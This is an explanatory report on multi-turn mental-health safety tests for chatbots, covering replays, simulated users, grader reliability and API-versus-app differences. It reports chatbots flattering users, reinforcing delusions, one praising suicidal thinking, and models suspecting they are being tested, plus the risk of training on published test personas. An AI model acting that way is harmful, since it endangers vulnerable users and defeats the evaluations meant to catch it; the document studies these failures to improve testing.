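| Model | One message showing clear risk | Conversation of several turns | Replay of a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 percentage points apart on single messages but 55 points apart in the replays. A developer with only the single-message scores would have seen two nearly identical models and missed that Opus 4.1 usually failed to recover once a conversation had gone wrong.

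The columns contain different cases, so the drops from left to right do not measure the effect of length. Opus 4.5 did better in the replays than in the other multi-turn conversations. But within each column the models faced the same kind of test, and the differences between them were far clearer in the longer tests.

The results were much worse in Anthropic's replays for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the small Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, but some users found this excessive, and it then reduced that tendency in Opus.

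The 10% is hard to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting for those in which Claude had behaved badly. If some of them needed little correction, the low rate is less alarming. Anthropic still concluded that all three models had significant room for improvement.

### Where the new model would have led the conversation

A new model that agrees with Sam after thirty turns of flattery from an older chatbot might never have flattered him itself. If it had talked with Sam from the start, it might have mentioned light and water in its second reply. Sam might then have dropped the idea, argued, or looked for a more agreeable chatbot. The transcript contains none of those conversations, so the replay can't score them.

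Replays can also make a new model look safer than it is. The model may pass every one because the old chatbot's grand claims are easy to recognise, but still lead users astray in quieter ways. For example, it might never call Sam a genius but help him every evening to plan a larger experiment. Histories written by GPT-4o will contain few examples of this behaviour.

Replacing each reply with the original one also prevents small effects from adding up. If the new model gently disagrees with Sam, the next history still shows the chatbot agreeing, and Sam's next message still thanks it for agreeing. Because each reply is scored separately, the test misses whether the model's doubts would gradually have changed Sam's mind, or whether its small concessions would gradually have made things worse.

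Anthropic's results suggest that recovering from a bad conversation and avoiding one are different abilities. Opus 4.5 did worst of the three models in the sycophancy replays, but it scored at least 70% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 when another model played the user from the start.

Replays closely match one situation in real use. When a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, some users return to conversations they began with the old model. The new model has to continue from replies it did not write, with a person who expects it to keep agreeing.

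## How do tests with simulated users work, and what have they found?

In a simulated-user test, a second model plays the user and reacts to each reply, so the test, unlike a replay, can show where the tested model would lead a conversation.

### How the loop runs

The tester starts with a persona prompt, which tells the second model whom to play. Sam's prompt would describe his belief about basil and jazz, his touchiness when doubted, and how hard he pushes. If Sam is adversarial, the second model plans ahead and picks the message most likely to draw a bad reply, as long as it fits his character.

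The user model writes Sam's first message, and the tester's software passes it to the tested model, which never sees the persona prompt. The software returns the reply to the user model, which writes Sam's second message. The conversation may stop after a fixed number of turns, or the user model may end it once it has elicited the targeted failure. A grader, usually a third model, then scores each reply, the whole conversation or both.

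Because chance affects the wording of both models, testers usually run each persona several times.

The design of the test affects the score. Tests with a gentle persona find fewer failures than tests with a pushy one, and a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If a test ends at the first failure, it can't show whether the model would have recovered. Scores of 95% from one laboratory and 90% from another are therefore weak evidence of which chatbot is safer, unless the personas, conversation lengths and graders match.

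### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI calls its simulated-user tests "dynamic" and describes the users as realistic but adversarial. It published the first results in the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* on March 3, 2026, and added results for GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
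|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.753 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.953 | 0.985 |
| Self-harm | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.955 | 0.977 |

Most of the largest gains came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those gains are more believable because OpenAI introduced these tests only shortly before GPT-5.3, so it probably had not trained GPT-5.2 to pass them. But scores were already close to the maximum. GPT-5.2 Instant had a perfect mental health score in the first table OpenAI published, even though the company had introduced the tests partly because its models were scoring near the maximum on the older ones.

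GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in both this test and the replay tests, although OpenAI did not see this decline in an online trial. OpenAI does not report how many conversations it used, how long they were or how they were graded. If the self-harm test had 1,000 replies, the fall from 0.920 to 0.911 would amount to nine replies, which could easily be due to chance.

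Results have been mixed since then. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, but Astra then improved on Sol in all three areas.

### From one message to a whole conversation

OpenAI's dynamic tests score every reply, so a model that gives nineteen good replies and one dangerous one scores 95% for that conversation. A parent or a regulator might prefer to know how many conversations contain at least one violation.

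OpenAI does not publish that figure. If every reply had the same chance *p* of complying, and one failure made another neither more nor less likely, the share of conversations with at least one violation would be

$$1 - p^{n}$$

where *n* is the number of replies. For GPT-5.3 Instant's mental health score and an assumed 20 replies, this gives 1 − 0.985^20, or about 26%.

Failures are probably not independent, and the same score is consistent with a wide range in how many conversations contain a violation. In a test of 100 conversations with 20 replies each, a score of 0.985 means that 30 of the 2,000 replies break the rules. Those 30 replies could be spread across 30 conversations or concentrated in just two, filling one and half of the other. The table gives the same calculation for all three of GPT-5.3 Instant's scores, with the lowest figures calculated for a very large test.

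| Test | Score per message | Share of 20-reply conversations with a violation, if failures are independent | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.992 | 15% | 0.8% | 16% |
| Mental health | 0.985 | 26% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Self-harm | 0.911 | 84% | 8.9% | 100% |

The true shares are probably below the figures that assume failures are independent. Some personas are much harder than others, so failures should cluster in those personas' conversations. A model also tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so one bad reply makes another more likely. A stopping rule could have the opposite effect. If OpenAI ended each conversation at the first violation, every failure would be in a different conversation.

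A small drop in the score per message could mean a much larger drop in the share of conversations without a violation. Under the independence assumption, August's drop from 0.967 to 0.901 on self-harm would raise the share of conversations with a violation from 49% to 88%, though both percentages may be far too high.

### Why a hard test does not give an everyday rate

These percentages don't describe ordinary ChatGPT users, because OpenAI chose personas in trouble and told the model playing the user to look for failures. Most people ask about things like homework, code or dinner, and even among people in distress, few plan their messages to get the worst possible answer.

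For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also tried a test meant to resemble real traffic. It took a broadly representative sample of people's conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details and had the new model rewrite the last reply. An automated system then labelled the results. OpenAI estimated that 99.9973% of the new model's replies would comply with the self-harm policy, which means about one in 37,000 would break it, compared with about one in 43 in the simulated conversations.

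The first figure looks more reassuring than it should because it covers replies to every kind of message, including requests for recipes. A failure that is very rare among all replies may not be rare among replies to people at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If that share also held for the GPT-5.4 sample, and every violation came in reply to such a message, about 5% of replies to these messages would break the policy. Both assumptions are rough, and the true figure may be much lower.

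### SIM-VAIL's thirty users

Academic researchers have published a much fuller account of a test of this kind. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, which ran on Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated red-teaming.

The researchers gave each simulated user one of five psychological vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. They combined each of these with one of six aims:

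- to have a distorted belief confirmed
- to get permission for a risky action, or help with it
- to get reassurance and so avoid something frightening
- to become close to the chatbot and depend on it
- to play down symptoms
- to glorify suffering or an extreme state of mind

One study used 30 personas, each of which talked to nine chatbots three times each, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure. The users were not allowed to ask for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot could not fail just by granting an openly forbidden request. A conversation ended when the user model judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. The median length was eight turns.

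The graders were also Claude models. Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations, and Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn. The study used 13 scales from 1 to 10, including ones for failing to respond properly to self-harm, playing along with delusions, encouraging dependence and expressing stigma. The main result was the score on a general scale for "concerning behavior".

Concerning replies were most common for simulated users with psychosis or mania and least common for those with OCD. Of the six aims, glorifying an extreme state, depending on the chatbot and seeking help with a risky action drew the worst replies, and asking for reassurance drew the least concerning ones. The chatbots gave significantly safer replies to a simulated psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims, so the aim alone does not explain the results.

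Risk also depended on how a simulated user's vulnerability combined with their aim, which a test with one persona per illness would have missed. OCD was usually a low-risk condition, but the risk was higher when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. Depressed users who glorified their distress received more replies that enabled self-harm.

The 13 scales overlap heavily. A single dimension, running from good therapeutic practice to broadly harmful behaviour, accounts for 62.4% of the variation. A second, which accounts for 8.5%, separates harms within the relationship, such as dependence and avoidance, from open stigma and harm to others. Conversations about mania and psychosis tended towards open harms, while those about depression, OCD and attachment tended towards relational ones. A developer that measured only open harms could miss much of what goes wrong in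 the latter conversations.

### Ten turns of rising risk

Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, fastest with the users who had mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four types:

| Type | What happened to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Hardly any increase |
| Gradual escalation | A steady rise over the turns |
| Early escalation | A rise after the first turn, with no later fall |
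| Recovery | A rise followed by a fall |

These four types are a convenient description and probably not distinct kinds of conversation. Sorting software will divide any set of curves into groups. On a common measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, four groups scored 0.323 and three scored 0.305. The conversations clearly followed more than one path, though. Scoring only the first reply would miss the gradual cases, and scoring only the last would miss that a chatbot had made things worse before recovering.

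The rise may have occurred because the chatbots drifted as the conversation grew longer, or because the simulated users, who were trying to cause a failure, pushed harder each time. The grader scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so the rise does not come from the grader reacting to earlier bad replies. But that design can't separate the effect of the chatbots' drift from that of the users' pressure.

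According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer raised a different problem with how the paper scored conversations that ended early. The researchers had used the last score for all the remaining turns, so a chatbot that would have calmed down on turn nine looked as if it never did. In response, they continued the shortened conversations to ten turns and found almost no difference.

The same reviewer pointed out that some users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, which the extra turns do not address. SIM-VAIL shows that risk can rise within ten turns, but not whether it keeps rising, levels off or falls over the next thousand.

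### Changing one message

The reviewer objected mainly to the name VAIL, which stands for "Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loop". In such a loop, a chatbot's supportive replies strengthen the user's problem, which then draws more such replies. Rising scores do not prove that a loop exists, because a chatbot might get worse whatever the user wrote.

Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore added two experiments. In each conversation, they identified the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour and was followed by at least one more turn. In the first experiment, they replaced the user message before that reply with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning.

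The second experiment replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was also safer than in an unchanged copy of the conversation. Over five further turns, the scores stayed 0.41 points lower on average, with no clear sign that the difference was fading.

The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, presents the second result as a route towards improvement. It is one, but a difference of 0.41 on a ten-point scale is small, so a chatbot that has started to go wrong would still do nearly as badly after one corrected reply. But the simulated user kept its adversarial instructions in both versions, so this test can't show whether a real person would calm down more after a good answer.

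Together, the experiments show that the simulated user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier messages both affect what the chatbot writes later. They do not show whether these conversations make a person more ill, because the persona prompt fixes what the simulated user believes and wants, and a model playing someone with mania cannot lose sleep.

High scores were common in conversations with chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found 518 of these 720 conversations (72%) suitable for the experiments, compared with only two of the 90 with Sonnet 4.5, which were too few to include. Sonnet 4.5 was also the turn-by-turn grader, so this contrast needs some caution.

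### Were the users and the grades believable?

Twenty-seven doctors in Britain and the United States rated a sample of 375 exchanges from SIM-VAIL. They judged 44% of the simulated users' messages to read as genuine, another 36% to be broadly plausible, and only 1% to be clearly artificial. Each doctor saw a single message and reply at a time, so the ratings don't measure whether a real person would behave this way for ten turns.

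The doctors also rated how concerning the chatbot's replies were. The correlation between a doctor and the automated grader was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Between two doctors it was 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the grader was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. This is fair, but the doctors' limited agreement with each other made that a low standard to meet. Two graders from different companies, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, agreed far more closely than the doctors did, with a correlation of 0.91, though they were rating overall risk in whole conversations, a somewhat different task. The models may be more consistent than people, or they may make the same mistakes.

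"Clinically validated" in the paper's title also makes the check sound stronger than it was. Seventeen of the 27 doctors did not give a specialty, and the other ten were six general practitioners, three non-specialists and an anaesthetist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, rated a third of the whole conversations and agreed well with the grader, but he had helped design the personas and the scales. His ratings were the only human check until peer review, when an editor and two reviewers asked for more and the researchers added the doctors in response.

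One reviewer asked whether a chatbot should do better than a kind person without training. Reassuring someone with OCD can keep the condition going, but most friends would do it too. The researchers said a chatbot should do better because it is always available, many people treat it as an authority, and it can repeat the same harmful pattern with a very large number of users. That is a good argument for scoring reassurance, but it also means that some of the replies SIM-VAIL rates "concerning" are ones a reader might have written to a friend.

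### Which chatbots did best

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, which is almost the minimum possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI.

Because Claude models played the users and graded the results, the researchers repeated Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9, still lower than GPT-5's own score in the original test. This makes favouritism a less likely reason for Sonnet's lead. The researchers say it rules favouritism out, but that would require GPT-5 to test the other chatbots as well. In a separate check, four models judged their own replies more leniently than other graders judged those replies.

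Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on SIM-VAIL but did much less well in Anthropic's replays, where it had to continue conversations that older models had begun, especially in the replays for sycophancy. SIM-VAIL starts every conversation from scratch, so it doesn't test that ability.

The researchers tested the models through the interfaces that companies offer to software developers, without the memory, standing instructions and extra filters of the consumer apps. They regard their results as a "risk floor" because 30 personas cannot represent everyone who is ill. The University of Oxford adds that the results do not estimate how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. "Floor" is therefore a confusing word, because the study shows that certain failures exist, but they could be much less frequent among real users than in a test that tried to cause them.

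The senior author, Matthew Nour, works for Microsoft AI, which paid for the doctors' ratings. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

### Transluce's 50,000 conversations

Transluce tried to make its simulated users more like real ones. According to Axios' *Study*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to adjust its 157 personas, which show suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It deliberately made many of them difficult edge cases, so even realistic personas do not represent typical users.

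Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations, with over a million messages. The study is far larger than SIM-VAIL, but its conversations are not much longer, averaging about 20 messages, or ten turns. Automated graders looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, and Transluce added them as it noticed them during the work.

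Like SIM-VAIL, the study found large improvements in newer models. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach other people. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, models from Chinese developers did worse overall and rarely directed users to human support.

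The remaining failures often began when a user asked for help with a task. For example, a user might ask for a story about a suicide, with details that suggested it was about themselves, and many models would help write it. Transluce treats this as a grey area. Fiction about suicide is legitimate, and refusing to write any would let down novelists and people who find that writing helps them. But the models often failed to detect when the story had become about the user's own situation.

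Models increasingly combine help and harm in the same reply. Axios describes replies that encourage the user to seek support and then supply the troubling material anyway. This is some progress, since older models were more likely to supply it without expressing any concern. But a single check can't grade such replies properly, because they pass if the grader looks only for mention of a crisis line and fail if it looks only for forbidden content. Transluce scored each behaviour separately, so its results can show both.

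Transluce's privileged access let it compare the consumer apps with the versions for software developers, which SIM-VAIL could not do. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the developer versions. This makes SIM-VAIL's use of the developer versions less worrying, at least for recent models. Transluce could not compare the two versions of GPT-4o and others of its generation because they were no longer available in the apps, where they may have behaved differently.

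Transluce depended for access on three of the companies it was judging, and it relied on two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, for the usage patterns of real users. It has published the template of its agreements with the three companies, along with the transcripts, personas and grading rubrics. Other researchers can therefore check much of the work, but not whether the usage patterns were complete.

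### Tests written by clinicians

Psychologists play the user in mPACT, a test from mpathic, which was founded by clinicians and advises AI laboratories. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed the test's suicide benchmark, which has 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Psychologists can draw on memories of real patients, which may produce subtler hints than a model would, but manual testing usually takes more labour and is less consistent.

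*New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (mpathic, 2026) reports that the models mostly avoided harmful replies about suicide but did less well at giving the support a clinician would expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score, and GPT-5.2 did especially well at avoiding harm. All the models did worse in conversations about eating disorders, where users often describe dangerous behaviour as dieting, discipline or fitness. Eating disorders were also the weakest category in OpenAI's own tests for teenagers.

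A third mPACT benchmark covers misinformation. mpathic found that a model can leave someone less well informed without stating anything false, for instance by presenting only one side of a question or sounding too certain. This was especially noticeable in conversations of several turns, where models gradually built on a user's flawed reasoning. Chatbots reinforce delusions in a similar way, but this pattern can also affect users who are not ill.

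Axios notes that the leading AI laboratories pay mpathic to improve their models in conversations like these. The company therefore has an interest in showing both that the problem is real and that its customers are making progress. It reports both, but its results also broadly match Transluce's.

VERA-MH's designers limited it to suicide risk so that they could define safe behaviour precisely. A chatbot could therefore score perfectly while encouraging dependence or mania. One model plays users who differ in how much danger they are in and how openly they talk about it, and another grades the conversations against a rubric written by clinicians. To check the grader, clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, rated the same conversations with the same rubric. SIM-VAIL's doctors instead rated each reply on a ten-point scale from safe to harmful, which leaves more room for disagreement.

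A preprint by Luke Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London used much longer conversations. They created one persona, Lee, whose curiosity about whether the world is a simulation grew into a delusion over 116 turns, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant recognised the danger and tried to bring him back to reality. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast reinforced his beliefs, and Grok also praised his suicidal thinking.

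Nicholls therefore argues that the harm results from how companies build and train their models and is not inherent in the technology. The two better models do show that a chatbot can stay safe for more than a hundred turns with a user like Lee. But the test used only one persona, so it doesn't show how these models would treat a different person, such as someone who is lonely but not deluded.

### What the results have in common, and when they arrive

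The studies agree that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic do much better than GPT-4o did, and that chatbots handle obvious crises better than indirect ones. Grok was the worst or among the worst in SIM-VAIL, in the conversations with Lee and in DelusionEval, which used real histories. The studies differed in their users, graders and conversation lengths, so their agreement is better evidence than any single ranking. The agreement is weaker on emotional reliance, which SIM-VAIL and OpenAI test directly but Transluce's personas were not mainly designed to explore.

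| Test | Who plays the user | Length of conversation | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dynamic tests | A model, adversarial | Not published | OpenAI's own, before release |
| SIM-VAIL | Claude Sonnet 4.5, adversarial | At most 10 turns | Nine, all released |
| Transluce | Models with 157 personas | About 20 messages on average | 77 variants, all released |
| mPACT, suicide benchmark | Psychologists | 10 to 15 turns | Six, all released |
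| Conversations with Lee | One persona | 116 turns | Five, all released |

Of the tests in this table, only OpenAI's could have changed a model before the public used it, but they also have the fewest published details. The outside studies describe their methods far better, but they came out after the models they tested. SIM-VAIL, for example, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 and appeared in the summer of 2026, when ChatGPT had already switched to later models.

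A developer could now run some of the outside tests itself before a release. SIM-VAIL's software and conversations are public, and Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, according to Axios. However, a developer can also train a model on the published personas and rubrics. A simulated user is harder to memorise than a fixed prompt because its messages vary, but a model could still learn to recognise the kind of person being simulated. Outside testers would then need to keep some personas private and replace them regularly.

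## How well do these tests stand for real use?

A developer can treat a test score as a forecast of real use only if the simulated user behaves like a real one, the grader judges replies soundly, and the tested model behaves like the product people use. Failures must also be about as common in real conversations as in the test.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Simulated users are generally easier to talk to than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated ones. A model summarised what each real user had wanted, such as a CV for a particular job. Seven simulators then pursued the same goals in conversation with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers labelled both sets for eight features, including the users' feedback, emotions and personal disclosures, and compared the overall patterns. Comparing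 patterns can reveal faults that a rater reading one conversation at a time would miss, such as an implausibly large number of delighted users.

Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that worked from a prompt alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also praised the chatbot much more and revealed more about their relationships and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests that use simulators may be too optimistic, because the chatbot is rarely tested with users who are curt, vague or dissatisfied.

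More detailed personas made the disclosures less realistic. When GPT-5.2 played "a human user", its mix of disclosures differed from that of real users by 58.0 on a scale where 0 means identical. With a persona written for the task, the difference rose to 91.5, and it also rose for the other two prompted models. This is a problem for tests of psychological harm, which usually rely on detailed personas. Morrin argues that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. If so, a simulated patient who explains everything makes the chatbot's task easier than it would be with those patients.

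The study is limited as evidence about those tests because only 62 of its conversations concerned mental health and none of its simulators were instructed to be difficult. OpenAI's tests and SIM-VAIL use adversarial users, which should push the scores in the other direction.

Training a simulator on real chats helps, but not in every respect. Liu and colleagues' seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and came much closer to the real pattern of feedback. But some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data, so the researchers expected it to do well. It also wrote too little, about 90 words per conversation, and the sadness in its messages did not vary between topics as it did in real users' messages.

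In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated users bring out the same faults in a chatbot as real users do. For 14 versions of Ash, a mental health chatbot, they compared how often its messages contained a fault in conversations with real users and with simulated ones. Six of the eight authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

| Simulator | Correlation with real fault rates |
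|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.484 |
| Kimi K2, prompted | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.3, trained on 160,000 real sessions | 0.528 |
| The same, after one round of adversarial training | 0.685 |
| After two rounds | 0.818 |
| After three rounds | 0.781 |

Ordinary training on real chats brought the overall number of faults close to the real level, but only adversarial training improved the correlation. In each round, the researchers train a second model to tell simulated conversations from real ones. They then find the messages that showed a conversation was simulated, generate eight alternatives for each, and train the simulator to prefer the most convincing.

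Fourteen chatbot versions is a small sample for this comparison. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.818, and about 0 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.528. The intervals overlap, so the gain is promising but uncertain. The method also needs many real conversations, which the developer of a new kind of product won't have before its first release.

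### What does agreement between graders show?

Researchers often report a grader's reliability as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders each pass 90% of replies, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

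*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models grade chatbot replies to people with psychosis. The researchers turned 16 published case descriptions into messages, collected replies from four models, and had two people answer seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They then settled their differences, and the researchers compared the agreed answers with those of three AI graders. Kappa was 0.75 for Google's Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three did no better than Gemini alone.

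The study measured agreement with two human raters who had no clinical training, although its title suggests agreement with clinicians. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists advised on the questions. The study shows that a good model can apply a checklist about as consistently as a careful lay reader, at least on 64 single replies.

Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. Gemini matched the human raters perfectly on whether a reply recommended professional help. But the majority vote's agreement with the raters was only 0.34 on whether a reply had embellished a delusion, which a test for delusions needs to judge correctly.

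Other studies have found the same split between concrete acts and matters of tone or judgment. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of conversations in which the user was equally distressed but had a delusion in only one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of undergraduates grade simulated conversations about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects. The table uses each study's own agreement measure, so figures are comparable only within a row.

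| What the graders judged | Between people | Between people and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Aquilina and colleagues: confirming delusions, enabling harm, directing users to help | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Aquilina and colleagues: four aspects of empathy | 0.27 to 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Kirgis and colleagues: referring the user to help | 0.68 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Kirgis and colleagues: harmful advice | 0.09 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

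Clinicians do not agree closely with one another. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time. If half the replies were acceptable, that would be a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.42 to 0.54. When doctors checked SIM-VAIL for Weilnhammer and colleagues, they agreed slightly more with the model grader than with one another.

A model can agree with two people more closely than they agree with each other. One possible explanation is that the model's ratings contain fewer random slips than each person's. Another is that the model picks up the obvious features that both people notice but misses the subtle ones that only one of them catches. Agreement figures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

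Consistent grading doesn't show that a rubric is right. Reese and colleagues count challenging a delusion as a fault, because it may lead the person to look for more evidence for the delusion, but Kirgis and colleagues count pushback as good behaviour. A chatbot that gently questions a user's belief would therefore lose marks in the first study and gain them in the second, even if every grader applied both rubrics perfectly. Clinical guidance allows a middle position, in which therapists may encourage a patient to re-examine a belief without arguing about it.

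A grader's mistakes can also make a model's failure rate look too low when failures are common and too high when they are rare. Suppose the grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the true failure rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 41%. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 2.8%, because most of the flagged replies are false alarms.

Large differences between models can hold up despite grading errors. Aquilina and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion to any degree, compared with 53 to 61% from three smaller models. No plausible grading mistake would reverse that order, but a difference of one percentage point would be much less reliable.

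### Is the tested model the one people use?

Most researchers test a model through its API, the interface for software developers, without the app's standing instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis and colleagues compared the API with the ChatGPT app for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in autumn 2025, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user willing to be led into delusions. For the ChatGPT half, research assistants copied each message into the website by hand.

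The graders marked every good or bad behaviour in a reply with a strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Good behaviours, such as referring the user to help | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse when tested through the API than in ChatGPT. The API version almost never referred the user to help, while the ChatGPT version did so about 40 times as often. The difference in bad behaviour had largely disappeared by turn 15, so whatever protected ChatGPT's users seems to have worked mainly at the start. For GPT-5, the difference in bad behaviour is small enough to be due to chance. This fits Transluce's later finding that recent apps were not generally safer than the API versions.

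GPT-5 showed about 85% less bad behaviour than GPT-4o through the API, but about 70% less in ChatGPT. Studies that use GPT-4o's API version as the baseline may overstate how much newer models have improved for ordinary users.

Kirgis and colleagues do not know what caused the differences. The standing instructions and filters are possible causes. OpenAI had also begun to redirect some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, but there was no sign that it did so in the API.

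The API version of GPT-5 also seems to have changed. Kirgis and colleagues compared their results from early October with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. On the same 14 opening messages, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but more good than bad in October. A difference in set-up between the two runs might explain some of this, but GPT-4o's results were nearly the same in both, which suggests that GPT-5 itself changed.

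The API name they tested, "gpt-5-chat-latest", points to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the likely cause is the safer GPT-5 that OpenAI put into ChatGPT on October 3. A test of a fixed version remains valid for that version, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety benchmarks are "practically for naught" if a model can change the next day. But a score is much less useful without a date and an exact version, and ChatGPT users usually cannot choose to stay on the tested version.

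### Memory and accounts

Kirgis and colleagues used new accounts and ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. This made the comparison cleaner but removed the memory that a chatbot would have of a long-term user. They suspect that this memory makes delusions worse but did not test this.

Memory could also make a chatbot safer. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's replies improved when it had safety notes from earlier chats. General memory could make a chatbot less safe if it stored a user's delusion as a fact about them, or stored a preference for having the delusion confirmed. To measure these effects, a tester would have to compare the same conversation in a new account and in one with months of history. Few outsiders have such accounts, and those who do can't share them without exposing someone's private life.

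Test results also depend on the age on the account, because OpenAI gives teenagers stricter rules and extra protections. An outside tester who uses an adult account or the API does not see what a teenager would see. Even with a teenage account, the tester cannot tell which filters were active for a given reply. This makes it hard for outsiders to settle disputes about method, such as OpenAI's objection in October 2026 to how Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens.

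### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Some models do suspect it, as Astra often did in Apollo Research's tests, but those scenarios concerned deception and sabotage, not distressed users.

Indirect evidence suggests that simulated users can be told apart from real ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector to spot their simulators, and it performed better as conversations went on. For the simulator without adversarial training, the correlation between the detector's output and the correct answer rose from 0.24 after one turn to 0.80 after ten. After three rounds of adversarial training, the correlation at ten turns was still 0.34. People who read a real and a simulated conversation in full picked the real one 67% of the time before the simulator's adversarial training and 55% after it, when guessing would give 50%.

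A chatbot has no such training in detection, and it may ignore even obvious clues. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, without pausing the chat. GPT-5 responded positively and did not question the timing.

A model that treats a conversation as a likely safety test may respond more carefully, but one that treats it as fiction may play along more readily, as the largest Qwen model sometimes did in DelusionEval. None of this evidence shows how often either happens with a simulated user in distress. Testers could learn more by having more and less realistic simulators play the same personas, then checking whether the model's safety score changes.

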